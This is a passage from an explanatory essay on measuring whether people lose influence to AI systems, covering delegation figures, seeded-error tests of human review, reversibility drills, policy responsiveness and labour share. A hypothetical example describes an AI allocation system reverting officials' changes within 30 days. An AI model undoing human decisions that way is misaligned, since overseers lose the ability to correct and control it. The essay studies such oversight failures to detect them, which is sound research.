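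Which decisions researchers measure matters as much. A committee that hands fifty minor planning applications to AI agents but still decides on the bypass itself has given up most of its decisions, but perhaps little that anyone cares about. The forum post about the remote control gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code but aren't necessarily disempowered in any important sense. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, researchers should measure influence over a few important outcomes. They would need to choose those outcomes before looking at the data, because otherwise they could always find some decision that people had kept or lost.

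The hardest cases involve power that people chose to hand over and can take back. Sienicki and Sienicki say that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action. They distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Someone could have little influence now and still be fairly safe from losing it permanently.

Suppose a woman lets an AI system choose her flat, but she can cancel with a month's notice and pick one of four flats herself. Her empowerment over where she lives is 0 bits over the next week but at least 2 bits over the next year, even if she never cancels, because the formula counts what she could do. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who reported only the first would call her powerless. If landlords stopped dealing with people directly, the figure for the year would also fall to 0, though her daily life would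 not have changed.

Ana's arrangement with the agents is even easier to end, since she can vote against them at any meeting. If she did, the power of each human would return to 0.25. She chose to follow the agents' advice, but Ben and Chloe never agreed to the arrangement, and they can't change any result until she ends it.

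## Which records would show a loss of influence that people do not feel?

The committee's minutes would show Ana's habit of voting with the agents, even if nobody on the committee felt that anything had changed. Most organisations keep such records, and they don't depend on anyone's mood. But a record is only useful here if a loss of influence would change it, and some of the most obvious records would look much the same either way.

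| Record | Pattern that would suggest a loss | Harmless cause of the same pattern | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions AI makes | AI chooses more of the aims as well as the methods | People hand over chores and keep the choices they care about | A few companies' figures about themselves |
| Quality of human review | Reviewers approve planted mistakes | The planted mistakes are harder to spot than real ones | Scattered studies, many of them in medicine |
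| Reversibility | Attempts to take decisions back fail, or cost more each year | Any change of system is expensive at first | Some well-documented cases, few routine tests |
| Response of policy to opinion | Policy stops following the public when the public and the powerful disagree | Courts protect a minority from the majority | A large American dataset that ends in 2002 |
| Dependence on people | Wages and taxes on wages shrink as a share of the total | Ageing, trade or an oil boom | Good official statistics |

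### Who makes the decisions?

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is created by people, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

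Some of these records would be hard to collect. National accounts don't separate AI from other capital, so a company that replaces a clerk with an AI subscription reports lower wages and a bigger software bill. Board minutes record that the directors approved a plan, even if an AI system wrote it and they never saw an alternative.

Other records would be easy to misread. A songwriter who writes whatever a streaming service's algorithm promotes counts as a human creator. A woman who revises a song with an AI system through forty drafts, until it is what she wants for her mother's funeral, counts as an audience for AI content, although she had more influence over her song than he had over his. Growth in the length and complexity of laws would also be hard to interpret, because it began decades before AI and a chatbot that explains laws could make them easier for citizens to use.

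Anthropic has published figures about its own use of AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures come from a stock-market filing covered in a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least some collaboration, in which Claude did large chunks under close human direction.

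Heavy use like this doesn't show that people have lost influence. Suppose an engineer asks for a page where customers can cancel a subscription with one click, and Claude writes all 600 lines of it. If she had asked for the page to offer a refund too, Claude would have written that. She wrote none of the code, but she determined everything about the page that she and the customers care about. She may even have gained influence, if she would never have had time to make the page without Claude.

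Counting code also overstates how much of the research AI is doing. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, points out that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of the job. According to Globaia, METR inspected Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

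A better metric would separate decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) made this distinction in about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software or do related work. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

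If the 70% fell to 20% over a few years, that would be more worrying than any rise in the amount of code. It still wouldn't prove that people had lost influence, since they might leave planning to Claude because its plans were what they wanted. The classifier identifies who proposed a plan, but not whether the plan would have been different if the person had wanted something else. The study also left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use and probably the ones in which people decide least.

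Outsiders can't easily check a company's figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

### Does anyone check?

In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work but said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They usually supervised the rest and checked the results. Checking takes longer as output grows. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reviewing code could not read 45 times as much with the same care, because that would take 45 hours a day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

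The simplest record of human review is the override rate, the share of an AI system's decisions that reviewers change. It is often very low. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Some clerks lacked the time, and some worried about what their supervisors would think.

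High override rates can be just as hard to interpret. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied a similar system for outpatients, in which doctors overrode about half of the warnings, and judged only about half of those overrides appropriate. The doctors were making their own decisions, but many had probably stopped reading the warnings.

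A low override rate could mean that the system is almost always right or that the reviewer is hardly looking. Suppose two benefits offices each use an AI system to decide 1,000 claims, and reviewers in each office override 20, a rate of 2%. In the first office, the system got 20 claims wrong and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it got 200 wrong and the reviewers caught 20.

A seeded-error test can distinguish the two offices. Someone adds known mistakes to the cases sent to a reviewer for approval and counts how many the reviewer catches. If each office planted 50 mistakes, reviewers in the first would catch nearly all of them and reviewers in the second about five. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends this test to find out whether people are rubber-stamping an AI system's decisions.

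The test can also reveal how often the system itself is wrong. Let e be the share of its decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and f the share of right decisions that they overturn by mistake. The override rate o is then

o = e × d + (1 − e) × f, which gives e = (o − f)/(d − f)

The planted mistakes give an estimate of d, and cases known to be correct give an estimate of f. In the second office, o is 0.02, d is 0.1 and f is 0, so the system is wrong in an estimated 20% of cases. This estimate is rough. If reviewers catch five of 50 planted mistakes, the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would put the system's error rate between about 9% and 60%. If d and f are equal, reviewers overturn right and wrong decisions equally often, so the error rate cannot be estimated from their overrides.

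Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran something close to a seeded-error test in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and they deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
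| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An auditor who looked only at cases with correct advice would have thought the three groups of radiologists almost equally reliable. When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists, who were much better at resisting it, gave the right answer less than half the time. However, no patient's treatment depended on these readings, and the radiologists might have been more careful if it had.

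Officials did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been, and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff evidently used other information they had about the families. So human review can work, at least when reviewers have information that the system lacks.

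To test influence, the planted cases should include departures from what people have decided they want, as well as factual errors. If a council has voted to house families near their children's schools, a planted case might assign a family an otherwise suitable flat across the city. A reviewer who approves it has missed a departure from the council's decision, even though the system has made no factual mistake.

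Seeded-error tests are practical. For many years, airports have inserted images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and told the screeners immediately afterwards. But the tests only cover failures that testers think to plant. A commenter on the forum post adds that oversight can fail even when reviewers spot the problem, because the organisation fears legal liability or responds too slowly. Testers should therefore record whether the decision changed, as well as whether the reviewer objected to it.

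### Can people take a decision back?

In Poland, clerks hardly ever changed the algorithm's decisions, but the country could still get rid of it. Campaigners and the national ombudsman objected to the algorithm, the constitutional court ruled against part of its legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned it in 2019. Someone who looked only at the override rate would have concluded that people had lost control of the system, and would have missed the great deal of influence that public institutions still had over it.

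England reversed a much larger set of automated decisions in four days. Schools had closed and exams were cancelled because of COVID-19, so in August 2020 the exams regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, lowering about 39% of them. Students protested, and the government agreed to use the teachers' grades instead. It could act so quickly because the teachers had already submitted them. If the model had produced the grades without them, the government would have had no other grades to use. The reversal still caused problems for universities, because many more students suddenly qualified for places that the universities had already given away.

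These cases suggest recording who has the authority to take a decision back, how long that would take, what it would cost, and whether anyone has tried. Moon and Boudreaux argue that organisations would need to keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures required to make decisions themselves. These can disappear while the legal right to overrule the AI system remains.

There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else could explain the fall. If AI did cause it, clinics that switched the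 system off would find fewer of these growths than they did before they introduced it, at least until the doctors had regained their skills.

An organisation could test whether it can still manage without its AI system by turning it off for one week every year. It would count the backlog and the mistakes, and compare them with the year before. Hospitals already practise working without their computers in case of a power cut or cyberattack. A drill could give false reassurance if managers chose a quiet week or brought back retired staff. It could also show that an insurer was able to process claims without AI but had little freedom to stop using it, because it would lose half its customers to faster rivals if it went without AI for long.

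The record is ambiguous if nobody has tried to take a decision back, as with the woman who never wanted a flat that her AI system hadn't chosen. Repeated attempts that succeed without becoming harder or more expensive would be good evidence against a loss of influence. Repeated failures, or attempts that became so hard or expensive that people stopped trying, would be evidence for one.

### Does policy follow what people want?

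Taking a system back affects one organisation, but political scientists have tried to measure the public's influence over a whole government by comparing laws with opinion polls. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. They estimated how strongly middle-income people and affluent people (those richer than 90% of the population) supported each change. They also recorded which interest groups were for or against it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

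The middle group's opinions predicted policy when considered alone. But the middle and affluent groups usually wanted similar things (the correlation was 0.78), so Gilens and Page used a statistical model to separate their effects. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the middle group's opinions had almost no effect. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when about one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. For the middle group, the rate stayed at around 30% regardless of how many supported the change.

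If this is right, most Americans often got what they wanted, but only because richer people wanted it too. They were like the residents of the second town, whose bypass went north because ministry engineers happened to prefer the same route.

Peter Enns (2015) objected that the two groups agree even more than they seem to. Suppose 40% of the middle group and 60% of affluent people support a tax cut, while 60% of the middle group and 80% of affluent people support a new road. The groups differ by 20 points on both policies, but both prefer the road. A government that listened to only one group would favour the road, whichever group it chose. Using Gilens's data, Enns found that even where the groups' levels of support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if the government had represented only the middle group.

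Gilens replied that democracy by coincidence is not enough. This seems right about influence. Enns shows that people with middle incomes lost little from any lack of influence. He doesn't show that policy would have changed if they had changed their minds and richer people had not.

Omar Bashir (2015) questioned whether middle-income Americans lacked influence. He tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which he knew how much influence the middle-income group had, and found that the method tended to underestimate it. He also noted that their model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopted. When middle-income and affluent Americans disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. Gilens disputed the assumptions behind the simulations in a reply the following year.

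Another team counted 185 questions on which a majority of the middle group disagreed with a majority of affluent people. Affluent people got their way on 53% of them and the middle group on 47%. This is much more equal than "almost no effect" suggests, but winning 47% of the time doesn't prove that a group has influence. Most proposals for change in the United States fail whoever supports them, so a group that opposes many of them will often win without doing anything. Also, 185 questions are too few to show how much influence each group had.

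The same method could help detect a loss of influence to AI. Researchers would check whether policy still changed with public opinion on issues where the public disagreed with the people or AI systems advising the government. It would be worrying if policy responded less each year in areas where officials relied heavily on AI, but as much as ever in other areas. Issues on which everyone agreed would reveal very little, however satisfied people were with the outcome.

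A weak link between public opinion and policy may be a sign that the courts are working, since a constitution may stop a government from doing what most people want, such as banning an unpopular religion. A strong link could also mislead researchers. If AI systems persuade people to support a policy before the government adopts it, policy will seem to follow opinion closely, so researchers would first need to find out what moved opinion. They would also need new data, because Gilens and Page's questions stop two decades before ChatGPT's release.

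### Do institutions still need people?

The last record would show how much a government depends on its people, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce. If all American workers stayed home for a month, the government would lose much of its income, but a government that got most of its taxes from AI companies might lose little.

Good figures exist for this kind of dependence. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, pay and benefits came to about 54% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% comes from a different measure that covers the whole economy. The International Labour Organization estimated the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

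The fall in the American figure is not good evidence of disempowerment by AI, because most of it happened between 2000 and the early 2010s. Economists have blamed trade with China, weaker unions, the growth of very large companies and older kinds of automation. A fall caused by AI would probably be faster, and largest in the industries that used AI most.

The American government still depends heavily on people who work. In fiscal year 2025, taxes on personal income provided about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while taxes on company profits provided less than a tenth. Personal income includes dividends and profits from selling shares, so these figures somewhat overstate the government's dependence on wages. If payroll taxes shrank to a tenth of revenue and taxes on AI companies' profits replaced them, a government could be well funded and have much less reason to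 worry about its workers.

Some countries already have budgets like this because of oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of governments that can ignore their citizens. Kuwait and Qatar fit this description, but people there reported some of the highest levels of choice and control in the World Values Survey. Norway is an exception, because its government earns a great deal from oil and gas but voters still regularly replace it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive for at least half a century when the government doesn't depend much on taxpayers.

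A fall in labour's share of income is therefore better treated as a warning of lost influence than as proof of it. It would show that people had lost one way to put pressure on those in power, perhaps years before any policy changed. If the share held steady while AI spread through the economy, this would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' account, which depends on AI replacing human work.

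### Comparing what people report with what happened

None of these records includes what people believe about their own influence, so researchers who want to know whether people would notice a loss need to collect data on those beliefs as well.

Anthropic has made a rough comparison of this kind. It used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work. Of those in the general workforce, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In the company's usage logs, only 47% of conversations looked like help. People may have been overestimating their own part in the work, but the interviews and logs covered different people, and users may have edited Claude's work later, which the logs could not record. The share was 52% in a later set of logs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), so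 the size of the gap depended partly on which months the company looked at.

A better design would ask people about particular decisions soon after they made them, then check the logs of those decisions. Suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate council flats, and officials approve each allocation. Every two years, researchers pick 400 recent allocations at random and ask the official who approved each one, "Who made this decision?" and "Could you have changed it?" The logs record who proposed the flat, whether the official opened the applicant's file, and whether anyone altered the result.

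The logs can't show what would have happened if the official had wanted something else, because usually she didn't. So the researchers also add practice applications from invented families. In 200 of these, the proposed flat breaks a rule that the council has set, and the researchers count how many the officials catch. In another 200, the researchers ask the official to choose a different flat, then check 30 days later whether the system has changed it back. The practice applications have to look real, or the system and the officials might treat them differently.

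The results might look like this if officials were losing influence without feeling it.

| Invented results | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials say they made the decision | 85% | 84% | 86% |
| Officials say they could have changed it | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Officials opened the applicant's file | 80% | 52% | 25% |
| Officials caught the broken rule | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| The official's change was still in place after 30 days | 90% | 71% | 48% |
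| Gap between believing a change was possible and its lasting | 2 points | 20 points | 42 points |

The first two rows hardly change, so a survey alone would have detected no problem. By 2031, nine in ten officials think they could have changed an allocation, but fewer than half of the changes last. With 200 applications in each test, the margin of error is at most about 7 points, so a fall of 42 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

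The gap could also close because officials come to believe they have less influence. If they discovered that their changes did not last, only 45% might say by 2033 that they could change an allocation. The gap would then be close to zero because their beliefs would be accurate, but they would have no more influence than in 2031. Researchers should therefore report the success rate as well as the gap.

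Officials' influence is also different from residents' influence. To test residents' influence, the council could change one of its rules at their request, perhaps by giving more priority to people with disabilities, and introduce the change first in half of the city's districts, chosen at random. If allocations soon changed in those districts but not in the others, residents would have had influence through the council, even if officials had read no files. The fall in the number of files that officials opened would then matter much less.

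Researchers would need access to the logs, and companies have begun to allow some access. Three outside groups analysed about 750,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026 without seeing the transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* (2026). For the paired design, researchers would also need the participants' permission to match their answers to their records, and the city's permission to plant cases.

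Before the first interview, the researchers should publish the results that would count against a loss of influence. For this city, they might require that officials catch at least 75% of the broken rules, that at least 85% of the officials' changes last, and that allocations follow the council's new rule within three months. If the AI system proposed every flat allocation in 2031 and the city still passed all three tests, the researchers should conclude that people had kept their influence over housing, even if most officials told the interviewers that the system now made the decisions.
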